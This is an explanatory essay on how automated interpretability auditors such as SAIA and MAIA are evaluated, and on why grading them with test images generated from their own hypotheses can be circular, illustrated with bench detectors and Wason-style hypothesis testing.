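# Circularity when an automated auditor stops and is graded on the same test

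## How an automated auditor forms, tests and reports a conclusion

An automated auditor is an AI agent that investigates another model and reports a conclusion about how that model behaves. Like a human tester, it looks at some of the model's outputs, guesses what drives them, tries further inputs to test the guess, and writes down the result. Researchers build such agents because testing by hand is slow, and a modern model has far more parts and behaviours than people can examine. They then need to check whether the agent's conclusions are right, and a common way of checking can be circular.

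Suppose a classifier scores pictures for containing a bench. An auditing agent tries some pictures and concludes that the classifier gives wooden benches higher scores than other benches. To check this, it has a language model write ten descriptions of wooden benches and ten of metal, stone or plastic ones, and an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures. The wooden benches score high and the others score low, so the agent stops and reports its conclusion. The researchers then grade the conclusion by generating ten more pictures of wooden benches and ten more of other benches in the same way. The scores again come out as expected, and the agent gets a high mark. But the second batch was always likely to agree with the first, because the same conclusion was used to decide what both would contain. If the classifier actually responds to parks, and the image generator tends to put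 wooden benches in parks and metal ones on station platforms, both batches would still appear to support the agent's conclusion.

The story is made up, but it resembles real work. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a vision auditor whose final check and grade are much like those in the story. The models they tried it on included a bench detector that relies on wood.

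### The audit loop

The model under investigation is the *subject model*. It can be a whole classifier, like the bench detector, or a small part of a network, such as a single neuron. A neuron's output, called its *activation*, is a number that rises for some inputs and stays low for others. Researchers choose the subject model and tell the auditor what they want to know about it. Sometimes they also provide a collection of inputs and a tool that finds the highest-scoring ones. Otherwise the auditor has to make up its first inputs.

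The agent uses the first results to write a *hypothesis*, a statement of what drives the subject model's behaviour that is precise enough to predict outputs. For example, "Wooden benches score higher than other benches" predicts something about a particular picture, while "The classifier treats some benches differently" is too vague to do so.

The *test generator* is the model or procedure that produces the inputs for checking the hypothesis. In the bench case, it is the language model that writes the descriptions together with the image generator that draws them. They receive only the hypothesis, so if it leaves out parks, they have no instruction to vary the park. The auditor could instead check its hypothesis on photographs that somebody collected earlier for another purpose, whose content the hypothesis could not have influenced.

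A *stopping rule* is the condition under which the auditor ends its investigation and reports. Often the agent simply uses its own judgement. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) let a run end as soon as the agent produced a final description. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule for an agent that analyses components of language models, which ran an average of 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. In *AnyBottle* (2026), an agent called MAIA labels visual concepts inside an image model. It is instructed to stop writing code when it is confident, and a further prompt makes it conclude after 25 rounds. The bench agent has a stricter rule, since it may stop only when the wooden and non-wooden pictures get clearly different scores. This is an improvement in one respect, because a confident agent with a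 bad hypothesis must now test it against some evidence, but it also makes the end of the search depend on a score on generated pictures.

The agent then *reports* its conclusion, usually in a sentence or two, and the researchers score it with a *grading metric*. If the metric needs test inputs, they have to be supplied a second time. The researchers can use inputs that existed before the audit began, or they can give the report to a test generator that writes new ones. In the bench case, they generate new inputs with the same recipe the agent used. A *mirrored metric* is a grading metric that repeats, or nearly repeats, the check in the stopping rule.

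The researchers want a conclusion that holds for a different set of inputs, the *reference distribution*, which someone has to fix without regard to the hypothesis. For a bench detector in a phone's photo library, these inputs might be the photographs people take. Twenty generated pictures of benches are a sample from a different distribution, and researchers can't tell from the pictures' scores whether they can substitute for the photographs.

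A high grade at the end of this loop can mislead for three reasons. The hypothesis may be able to pass the tests even if it is false. The auditor may have stopped because a noisy score happened to be high, in which case that score overstates how good the conclusion is. And the auditor and the grader may make the same mistakes, so that an error in the conclusion doesn't lower the grade.

### Why graders ask what a conclusion predicts

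Nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so an evaluator can't simply compare the agent's conclusion with it. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but it leaves no record of which input features the finished model relies on.

Human experts have partly explained how some models work, and researchers can use these explanations as an answer key. Haklay and colleagues tried this with six published analyses of how language models perform small tasks, and their agent seemed to do well. However, the answer key proved unreliable. One published analysis had described a component as attending to the previous word or word-piece, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary text samples, the previous item received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The language model behind their agent also showed signs of having memorised the published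 findings on at least one task, so agreement with the experts did not always mean that the agent had discovered anything.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use *planted ground truth*, where researchers build a behaviour into a subject model so that they know the right answer in advance. The detector that relies on wooden benches is an example. This method works only for models built for the purpose, and planted behaviours tend to be simpler than the ones that training produces.

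An explanation can still be graded by how well it predicts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the goal of an explanation as approximating the function from inputs to activations in human-readable form. On this view, a good explanation lets a reader predict which inputs will produce a high activation. A grader can test this without knowing the true explanation, using only the proposed explanation, some inputs and the subject model's responses.

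"Wooden benches" and "benches in parks" make the same predictions wherever wood and parks go together, so a predictive score can separate them only if the test set includes wooden benches indoors or metal benches in parks. Oikarinen and colleagues advise that the data used to evaluate an explanation should not overlap with the data used to produce it. The bench researchers followed this advice by grading on twenty new pictures. This rules out the crudest kind of circularity, but it doesn't ensure that the test set can separate the two explanations.

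### Where the test inputs came from

Scoring machine-written explanations by prediction became popular in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of GPT-2 XL's training text through it, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron from the five excerpts with the highest activations. Then, acting as a simulator, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted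 and the real activations.

So the test inputs were existing text, chosen without using the description. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. For this reason, Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts on which the neuron was most active. The mixture over-represents strong activations, but the neuron's activity, not the description, still determines which excerpts are added to the random ones.

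Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned in its summary of the work that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on text unlike the test text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then used a different test on the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment, treating each description as a yes-or-no prediction of when the neuron would fire. Precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted firings did not happen, and recall was 0.50, so half of the actual firings were missed. These figures are not on the same scale as a correlation, but they are low for the best-explained neurons in the model.

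*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the same month and took the opposite approach to test inputs. Its method used a language model to summarise the phrases that most strongly activated part of a network, then used a language model to generate ten phrases similar to the concept in that summary. The score was how much the new phrases raised the response above its level on unrelated text. The explanation therefore determined one of the two sets of text used to test it. Generating examples is useful in practice because a neuron may respond to something so rare that a ready-made collection contains no examples of it.

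FIND, a benchmark Schwettmann and colleagues released in September 2023, took its test inputs from planted ground truth. It contains over 2,000 small functions whose workings are known. One returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". An agent can run a function on any inputs but cannot look inside it. In one run, GPT-4 investigated a function that scores words for their connection with road transport. It first tried everyday words, of which "car" scored 0.98 and the rest almost nothing. It then tried other vehicles, and "bus" scored 0.98, "boat" close to zero and "train" 0.13. After a last round with motorcycles, helicopters and submarines, it reported that the function picks out ground transportation vehicles. It did not follow up on the low score for "train", which was evidence against that wording.

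The agent chose every input in that search, but Schwettmann and colleagues built the grading inputs from the true function. For the capital-city example these include Peru and Argentina, so an agent that never tried South America will lose marks. The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. This was largely because of its choice of inputs, since agents tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which are no help in identifying a function that responds to spiders. When the researchers gave the GPT-4 agent a few relevant examples to start with, its success rate on functions of this kind rose from 0.56 to 0.89.

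*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, April 2024) introduced MAIA, the agent that *AnyBottle* still uses. MAIA is a vision-language model with tools for studying neurons in image models. It can retrieve the 15 photographs from a standard collection that activate a neuron most, generate new images, and edit existing ones. To grade MAIA's descriptions, the researchers collected descriptions of the same neurons from an older captioning method called MILAN and, for a quarter of the neurons, from a human expert. GPT-4 turned each description into seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. From the pooled prompts for each neuron, GPT-4 then selected the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst, and an image generator produced the pictures.

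Pooling gives some protection, because a description may be tested on images that a rival description suggested. But every prompt still comes from one of the descriptions, and if they all miss what the neuron responds to, the pool may well miss it too. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the method is mainly useful for comparing labelling procedures, and is informative only if those procedures produce relevant prompts. They added a separate test on 85 artificial neurons built to have known labels. Human judges who could see the true label preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to the human expert's 53%. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warned that MAIA needs human supervision to catch confirmation bias.

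A month later, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) turned the method of generating test inputs from an explanation into a general benchmark, *CoSy*, for descriptions of neurons in image models. An image generator draws pictures of whatever the description names, and ordinary photographs serve as controls. One of CoSy's two scores, the AUC, is the proportion of picture-and-photograph pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more strongly. The score expected by chance is about 0.5. Kopf and colleagues checked the method on neurons whose correct labels are known, and the correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 while random ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The benchmark can therefore distinguish correct labels from random ones, but this check did not test the harder task of distinguishing correct labels from nearly correct ones.

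Kopf and colleagues also noticed that one method, INVERT, was graded on the same measure it maximises when choosing descriptions, AUC. INVERT had the highest AUC for most of the models they tried, and they cautioned that the metric might favour it. On CoSy's other score, the difference in average activation, a competitor called CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT on all the convolutional networks (an older and still common design for image models). INVERT's descriptions scored well on both measures, so the shared measure probably did not create its good results, though it may have determined its rank.

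In that case INVERT and its grader shared a formula but not images, since INVERT worked from existing ones. Later methods have come closer to sharing both. *LINE* (2026) uses generated images to help describe neurons and is graded with CoSy, which the paper says makes its test images "similarly to how LINE generates concept images".

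## A vision auditor whose stopping check resembles its grade

SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent) is a vision auditor that Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. A user gives it an image classifier and an object, such as a vase, and SAIA looks for features of a picture that raise or lower the classifier's score even though the object is present either way. For example, it might report that the classifier relies on flowers to recognise a vase, which means the classifier is likely to miss empty vases.

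SAIA is based on MAIA and keeps its tools for retrieving, generating and editing images. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes short programs that use these tools and run the classifier on the results. It can also have another model describe an image without telling that model the current hypotheses. The main change is that SAIA must check its conclusion before reporting it, and it goes back to experimenting if the check fails. MAIA reports its conclusion once it is confident.

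### The check that ends a run

The agent begins each round by experimenting freely. Li and colleagues instruct it to list several hypotheses, test all of them, and write a final description only when it is confident in one. They also suggest checking the setting, the people in the picture, lighting and camera angle, and accidental correlations. Their two sample answers describe a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches.

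SAIA then checks the conclusion, a step Li and colleagues call self-evaluation. A language model receives the conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. All twenty pictures must contain the object. An image generator draws them, the classifier scores them, and SAIA compares the average scores of the two groups. If the averages differ by more than a threshold that Li and colleagues set empirically, the run ends and SAIA reports the conclusion. Most runs end after two to four rounds. If no conclusion has passed after ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that scored best. A ten-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

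This check needs no answer key, so SAIA can use it on a real model as easily as on one built for a benchmark. Li and colleagues describe it on their project page as a test on "unseen test cases". The agent has not seen these pictures before, but the conclusion being tested determined what the image generator put in them.

After a failed check, SAIA receives the twenty pictures with their prompts and scores, together with the ten real photographs that the classifier scores highest. Li and colleagues describe the failed conclusion to it as the proposal of "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent less inclined to defend it. They also tell it to group the high-scoring pictures together, whichever set they came from. The photographs can help a great deal because the hypothesis had no influence on them. For example, if SAIA had concluded that a bench detector relies on parks, it could see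 from photographs of wooden benches on porches and in museums that parks are not the answer. However, SAIA makes this comparison only after a failed check. A conclusion that passes ends the run, even if the photographs would have counted against it.

The conference poster by Li and colleagues shows a SAIA run on a suit detector. SAIA looks at the highest-scoring photographs, tries black suits and corporate settings, and concludes that the detector relies on corporate settings. The first check doesn't support this, because some suits in corporate settings score low and some suits elsewhere score high. SAIA next tries different camera angles, compares men with women, and concludes that the detector relies on a man wearing the suit. It stops after the second check, for which the poster shows three pictures from the "high" group with scores of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and three from the "low" group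 with scores of 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

So the check can reject a bad hypothesis. Corporate settings made little difference to the score, even in pictures designed around them, and twenty pictures were enough to show this.

### The same recipe in the grade

Li and colleagues grade SAIA's final description with a *predictiveness score*. The procedure, which they introduce with the words "Similar to the self-evaluation score", closely follows the one for that score. The description again leads to ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and the classifier scores them. Unlike in the self-evaluation, Li and colleagues then use a cut-off to label each actual score as high or low, and they report the proportion of pictures predicted correctly. A description unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would be right about half the time.

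Comparing averages can give a different impression from counting correct predictions. Suppose that five of the "high" pictures score 0.9, the other five score 0.3, and all ten "low" pictures score 0.2. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.2, which looks like a clear separation. With a cut-off of 0.5, though, only 15 of the 20 predictions are correct, so the predictiveness score is 0.75. The grade can therefore reveal that a conclusion holds for only some of its own examples. But neither the grade nor the check can distinguish wood from parks if the generated pictures always show them together. This shared limit makes predictiveness a mirrored metric, even though it is calculated differently.

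Li and colleagues cite CoSy as a precedent for their score. But Kopf and colleagues used ordinary photographs as controls, so in CoSy the description determines only one of the two groups of images, while in SAIA's grade it determines both. SAIA needs benches in both groups to test whether a bench detector scores wooden benches higher than metal ones, because the detector will score almost any bench above a photograph of something else. The drawback is that a language model working from the hypothesis now has to supply the counter-examples too.

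SAIA's grade also lacks a safeguard that Rott Shaham and colleagues used for MAIA, which was to pool prompts from rival descriptions. Li and colleagues instead generate a separate set of pictures for each description. When SAIA and a rival disagree about a detector, neither has to predict the scores of the other's pictures, which are the most likely to show who is right.

It also matters which models wrote the prompts and drew the pictures, but the paper's main text and appendix disagree about this. The appendix names GPT-4o as the prompt writer for self-reflection and lists two image generators, Flux and DALL·E 3, marking DALL·E 3 as "used for the evaluation". If "evaluation" means the final grade, the graded pictures may have come from a different generator than those in the check. A conclusion that passed the check only because of how the first generator draws might then have lost marks.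 But the phrase could also refer to self-evaluation or to the experiments as a whole. The grading procedure starts by generating images, which suggests that Li and colleagues made new ones instead of reusing those from the check. That would prevent SAIA from getting credit twice for the same lucky pictures. But prompts written from the conclusion would still determine what the new pictures showed, whichever generator drew them.

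### Results on 130 planted attributes

The main experiment uses 130 detectors, each with a planted dependence on one attribute. The paper's appendix lists 31 that depend on the colour or material of the object, and 40 that depend on its surroundings or state, such as a bird on a beach or a keyboard that someone is typing on. Another 30 follow stereotypes about gender and age, like a tie detector that prefers men, and 30 more reverse the stereotypes, so that the tie detector prefers women. (These lists add up to 131, one more than the stated total.)

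Each detector combines two existing models. One gives a score *s* for the presence of the object, and the other decides whether the attribute is present. The poster by Li and colleagues sets out the rule for the final score:

- If there is no object, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
- If both the object and the attribute are present, the score is *s*.
- If the object is present without the attribute, the score is (1 − α) × *s*.

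The number α sets how strong the dependence is. Suppose a bird on a beach scores 0.8. If α is 0.9, the same bird away from the beach scores only 0.08. If α is 0.5, it scores 0.4, which is harder to tell apart from ordinary variation between pictures. Li and colleagues tested both values.

Even a perfect description will lead to some wrong predictions, because the image generator may fail to draw the beach or the second model may fail to recognise it. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues also scored the predictiveness of each detector's true description, and they treat the result as an upper bound.

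SAIA's average predictiveness rises over the rounds and approaches this bound for both values of α. When the dependence is weaker, scores are lower and SAIA needs more rounds to reach its best. Scores are also lower for detectors that reverse a stereotype, although they improve with more rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's existing beliefs limit the hypotheses it considers and may introduce confirmation bias. They add that SAIA may be less reliable on rare or unusual concepts, because it depends on the quality of the generated images.

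The comparison with the true description is helpful, because a score of 0.85 would mean something different if the true description scored 0.87 than if it scored 1. But a description can score almost as high as the true one without being nearly true, because it only has to produce pictures that the classifier scores as expected. A false description could even score higher. For example, "wooden picnic benches" might beat "wooden benches" if the image generator draws picnic benches in more obvious wood.

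Some of the rise may also come from the procedure itself. SAIA runs until a conclusion does well in self-evaluation, or else returns the best one it found. Self-evaluation scores should therefore also rise over the ten rounds, and Li and colleagues report in their appendix that they do. A grade based on the same method is likely to rise with them, although gains from luck in a noisy check would not carry over to new pictures.

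Li and colleagues have a good answer to the suspicion that SAIA wins merely by selecting conclusions that score well. They compared it with three other methods. One, modelled on MILAN, writes a description from the highest-scoring images without doing any experiments. Another is a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and language model but no self-reflection. The third runs ten of these agents independently on each detector and keeps the conclusion with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA scored significantly higher than even this third method, which selects its conclusions using the grading metric itself.

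Selection alone therefore doesn't explain SAIA's advantage. Unlike the ten agents, SAIA can use the wrong predictions from a failed conclusion to design its next experiments. The comparison would be less convincing if all ten agents had made much the same guess, which is possible because they share a language model and have access to the same photographs. SAIA's own ideas seem to vary widely. Li and colleagues found that its hypotheses for each detector had an average similarity in meaning of 0.073, compared with 0.094 for the true descriptions of all 130 detectors, which involve many different objects and attributes.

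Feedback from the check evidently helps SAIA find descriptions that score high on predictiveness. To test whether these descriptions are also closer to the truth, Li and colleagues needed a measure that did not use pictures made from them.

### Comparing the descriptions with the truth

Because the attributes were planted, Li and colleagues could give GPT-4 the true description of a detector along with two candidates, one from SAIA and one from a competing method, and ask which candidate was closer in meaning to the truth. They repeated each comparison ten times and averaged the results. GPT-4 acted as a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. The comparison uses no new pictures, so a false description can't benefit from having led to pictures that happen to support it.

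With strong dependence (α = 0.9), the judge preferred SAIA's descriptions 59%, 60% and 62% of the time against the three competing methods. Choosing at random would give 50%. With weak dependence, the judge preferred SAIA's descriptions less often than this.

SAIA is ahead here too, which supports the claim that its descriptions are better. Its advantage looks modest partly because the judge has to choose even when the two descriptions are equally good. Suppose SAIA's description is clearly better for 20% of the detectors, and for the rest both methods are right or equally wrong, so the judge in effect chooses at random. SAIA would then win the 20% outright and half of the remaining 80%, for a total of 60%. It would also get 60% if it were better on half of the detectors, worse on 30% and equal on the rest. In both cases, we can't tell from the figure how often SAIA identifies the planted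 attribute, because a wrong description can still win if the other method's is worse.

An agent that runs more experiments doesn't always reach better conclusions. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a much simpler method, in which a language model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. Overall, the agent's explanations matched those of human experts no better than the simpler method's did. The result is only loosely comparable with SAIA, because their agent analysed parts of language models and had no separate check to pass. Some of the expert explanations were also doubtful. Still, the result is a reason to look for evidence of SAIA's improvement other than a score that its own procedure is designed to raise.

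### Detectors with two attributes

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues recorded how often SAIA found the right answer. They built ten more detectors, each with two planted attributes. Five require both for a full score, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. The other five require either one, so a wooden bench in a street and a metal bench on a beach would each get a full score. The table shows how many detectors fell into each category.

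| Full score requires | Auditor | Both attributes found | One found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When the detector requires both attributes, SAIA does far better than MAIA, and Li and colleagues credit the self-evaluation check. For example, if SAIA concludes only that the detector responds to wooden benches, the language model will generate prompts for ten wooden benches in various places. Most won't be on a beach, so they will score low and the conclusion will fail the check. That failure can prompt SAIA to look for another attribute. With only five detectors, the success rate is uncertain, but four successes against none is a large difference.

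SAIA does much worse when either attribute is enough. Li and colleagues write that the difficulty "likely arises from terminating the process once one attribute is found". This explanation fits the results poorly, though it is plausible, because a conclusion that mentions only one attribute can still predict the scores of its own test pictures. SAIA found exactly one attribute for only one of the five detectors. For three it found neither, the same number as MAIA.

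An explanation in the appendix fits these three cases better. The agent had trouble isolating the planted attributes and sometimes reported features that tend to occur with them. When it audited the detector that responds to wooden benches or benches on beaches, it concluded that the detector favours "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Li and colleagues presume this happened because traditional park benches are often wooden. The description mentions neither wood nor beaches, yet an image generator that followed it would probably draw many wooden benches, and the detector would give those a high score. Here SAIA seems to have settled on the wrong attribute, so telling it to continue until it found a second one would not have been enough.

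### A check on real photographs

Li and colleagues also used SAIA on two widely used models with nothing planted in them, CLIP and YOLOv8. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a phrase, such as "A picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8 detects objects and people. SAIA concluded, among other things, that CLIP relies on traditional laboratory settings to recognise scientists and that YOLOv8 favours views of bikers from behind or at 45 degrees.

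These conclusions can't be compared with a true description, so Li and colleagues tested them on real photographs. For each of five concepts, they used SAIA's conclusion to select one group of photographs with the relevant attribute and one without it, then compared the groups' average scores. The table lists these averages beside those for generated pictures and adds the difference between the groups with and without the attribute.

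| Model and concept | Generated, with / without | Difference | Photographs, with / without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

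All five differences are in the predicted direction, which Li and colleagues take as strong support for the agreement between generated and real images. For all three CLIP concepts, the difference is smaller in photographs than in generated images, and for wine glasses it almost disappears, but for the two YOLOv8 concepts it is larger. CLIP and YOLOv8 calculate their scores differently, so a difference of 0.04 for one cannot be compared directly with 0.15 for the other. Without the number of photographs and the variation among them, it is hard to know whether a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is more than chance.

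The biker result shows why the photographs were worth adding. The generated pictures gave SAIA's conclusion very little support, with averages of 0.35 and 0.32, while the photographs gave it much more. The photographs also remove one possible source of error, since their combinations of details don't come from an image generator.

But Li and colleagues still used the conclusion to choose the photographs, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The bikers photographed from the wrong angle had an average score of 0.03, so YOLOv8 hardly detected them. The angle could be responsible, but so could a greater distance from the camera or a car in front of the bicycle, if those were more common in that group. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare photographs in which the bikers were equally large and visible.

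A conclusion can also go beyond what the photographs test. SAIA's full conclusion about teachers was that CLIP relies on "authority signals in conventional classroom settings rather than actual pedagogical engagement", but Li and colleagues describe the attribute they checked as reliance on classroom settings. A higher score for teachers in classrooms supports that part of the conclusion but doesn't show whether CLIP also responds to a teacher helping a pupil.

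## When tests written from a hypothesis cannot refute it

A false conclusion can pass SAIA's check and still receive a good grade if the generated pictures rarely include cases where the conclusion is wrong.

### The score and the accuracy it stands in for

Suppose that a hypothesis sorts inputs into those that should score high and those that should score low, and that a cut-off sorts the subject model's actual scores in the same way. Let *a* be the share of predicted-high inputs that score low, and *b* the share of predicted-low inputs that score high. If the test has equal numbers of each, the proportion of correct predictions is

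1 − (*a* + *b*) / 2

This is the *balanced score*. SAIA's predictiveness score is an example.

The researchers would like to know how accurate the hypothesis is on the reference distribution, which has error rates of its own. Call these *A* and *B*, and let *p* be the share of reference inputs that the hypothesis predicts will score high. The accuracy is then

1 − *pA* − (1 − *p*)*B*

Accuracy weights the two kinds of error by how common each prediction is, while the balanced score weights them equally. Anyone who knows *p* can correct for this difference. The bigger problem is that *a* and *b* are measured on inputs the test generator made, so they may be very different from *A* and *B*.

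A *self-confirming test distribution* is a set of test inputs, produced from a hypothesis, in which cases that would refute the hypothesis are rare or absent. Because *a* and *b* count refuting cases, and a true hypothesis has none, we should see low values if the hypothesis is true, but also if it is false and the test is self-confirming. We can distinguish these possibilities only by testing on the reference distribution, which includes the cases that refute a false hypothesis.

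### Wooden benches and beaches

One of the detectors that Li and colleagues built gives a bench a full score if it is wooden or on a beach. Suppose an auditor's hypothesis is that wooden benches score high and all others score low. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the detector makes no mistakes and the image generator always draws the right material. Every wooden bench then scores high, so *a* is 0. If 5% of the non-wooden benches are on a beach, *b* is 0.05 and the balanced score is 0.975.

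Now take reference images in which half the benches are wooden, half are on a beach, and the two are independent.

| Reference image | Share | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | 1/4 | High | High |
| Wooden, elsewhere | 1/4 | High | High |
| Not wooden, on a beach | 1/4 | Low | High |
| Not wooden, elsewhere | 1/4 | Low | Low |

The hypothesis is wrong about one image in four, so its accuracy is 0.75. It also misses a third of the benches that score high.

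More pictures from the same generator would not help, because they would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. With ten non-wooden benches, there is a 60% chance that none is on a beach, in which case the hypothesis gets a perfect score. With a thousand, the score would be close to 0.975.

Varying the backgrounds would make the score more accurate. If half the non-wooden benches were on a beach, *b* would be 0.5 and the score would fall to 0.75, which equals the accuracy because the test would have the same mix of wood and beaches as the reference images. If all the non-wooden benches were on a beach, the score would be 0.5, and a hypothesis that is right three times out of four would look worthless. A test generator can therefore understate a hypothesis's accuracy as well as overstate it.

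The figure of 5% is invented, but Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*. They replaced an object mentioned in a prompt with a blank and counted how often an image generator drew it anyway. Across eight generators and four kinds of prompt, the average was never above 9%. For FLUX.1-dev, the generator that Li and colleagues name for SAIA's check, it was 2% or 3%. Many of these objects, such as tigers and cucumbers, had little to do with the scene, whereas a beach is a fairly natural place for a bench. Li and colleagues also want the prompts to be diverse, with everything free to vary except the attribute being tested. One beach among ten metal benches is therefore quite possible, but it would only lower the score to 0.95.

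Pictures predicted to score low have another problem, which works against the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues found that when a prompt named an object and said it should be absent, FLUX.1-dev drew it 43% of the time. Three proprietary generators did so at most 12% of the time, though their rates were between 28% and 55% on prompts written by ordinary users. A request for "a bench with no wood" may therefore produce a wooden bench, which will score high and count as an error even if the hypothesis is true. At a rate of 43%, a true hypothesis would get a balanced score of 0.785, below the 0.975 of the false one. Asking for a metal bench avoids this problem, but not every attribute has an opposite to ask for instead.

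### Classrooms and blackboards

Refuting cases were rare in the bench example, but they can also be absent altogether. Suppose a classifier for teachers responds to blackboards, and the auditor hypothesizes that teachers in classrooms score high and other teachers score low. If the image generator draws a blackboard in every classroom and nowhere else, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the balanced score is 1. "In a classroom" and "with a blackboard" then describe exactly the same generated images, so no number of these images could show which feature the classifier responds to.

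Suppose half the real reference photographs of teachers are taken in classrooms, and a blackboard is visible in 70% of those and 10% of the others. The classroom hypothesis is then right about 70% of the classroom photographs and 90% of the others, for an accuracy of 0.8. The classroom is a *proxy*, a feature that predicts the score only because it tends to accompany the real cause, here the blackboard. Unlike the bench hypothesis, which named one of the two things the detector responds to, this one names none.

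Real generators are probably not this consistent, but there is evidence that they tend this way. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) describes how image generators frequently add objects that the prompt never mentioned because they assume those objects belong in the scene. The low rates that Huang and colleagues measured don't contradict this, because a tiger is much less expected in a meeting than a blackboard is in a classroom. According to *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025), generators also often fail when a prompt combines things that rarely appeared together in their training data. "A classroom with no blackboard" is an awkward prompt because it goes against a common association and relies on the word "no".

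Li and colleagues found that their image generator almost always drew a man when they asked for "a person wearing a tie". An auditor using it might hypothesize that a tie detector prefers ties that somebody is wearing, when the detector actually relies on the wearer being a man. The pictures predicted to score high would nearly all show men, and those predicted to score low might show ties on hangers or in shop windows. The scores would match the prediction without revealing that the detector relies on gender.

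### What positive and negative tests can reveal

Peter Wason published an experiment on a version of this problem in 1960. He showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2" and tried further examples of it, such as 6, 8, 10. These always fitted, because the rule was "increasing numbers". People grew confident in a wrong answer, which Wason attributed to their seeking confirmation.

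In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) called a case that the hypothesis predicts will have the property a positive test, and a case that it predicts will lack the property a negative test. They argued that whether either kind can refute a false hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis compares with the truth. The table applies their analysis to the hypothesis that a detector gives high scores to wooden benches and low scores to everything else.

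| What the detector really responds to | The hypothesis is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood or a beach | Too narrow | None | Metal bench on a beach |
| Wood and a beach together | Too broad | Wooden bench in a street | None |
| A beach | Overlapping with the truth | Wooden bench in a street | Metal bench on a beach |
| Metal | Entirely separate from the truth | Any wooden bench | Any metal bench |

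Wason designed his task so that participants were in the position of the top row, where positive tests are useless. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", "increasing by 2" would have been too broad, and only a positive test, such as 1, 3, 5, could have exposed the error.

Even in the top row, most negative tests fail to refute the hypothesis. A metal bench in a street scores low, just as the hypothesis predicts. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), which sets language models a version of Wason's task, similarly notes that a case outside a too-narrow hypothesis refutes it only if the case falls inside the true rule. This fits SAIA's better results with detectors that need both attributes than with those that need only one, because only a particular kind of non-wooden bench can expose a hypothesis that has left out an alternative.

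Klayman and Ha also showed that positive testing is often the better strategy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stars have planets, and that an astronomer's hypothesis also picks out 100 stars but is right about only 60 of them. It has then wrongly included 40 stars and missed 40 others. The wrong inclusions are 40 out of 100, so a positive test has a 40% chance of refuting the hypothesis. The missed stars are spread among the other 900, so a negative test has a chance of about 4.4%. In the notation used above, whenever a hypothesis picks out as many cases as the truth does,

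*A* = *B* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

When something occurs in fewer than half of cases, *A* is therefore larger than *B*, so a positive test, such as looking for planets where you expect them, is more likely to find an error than a negative test.

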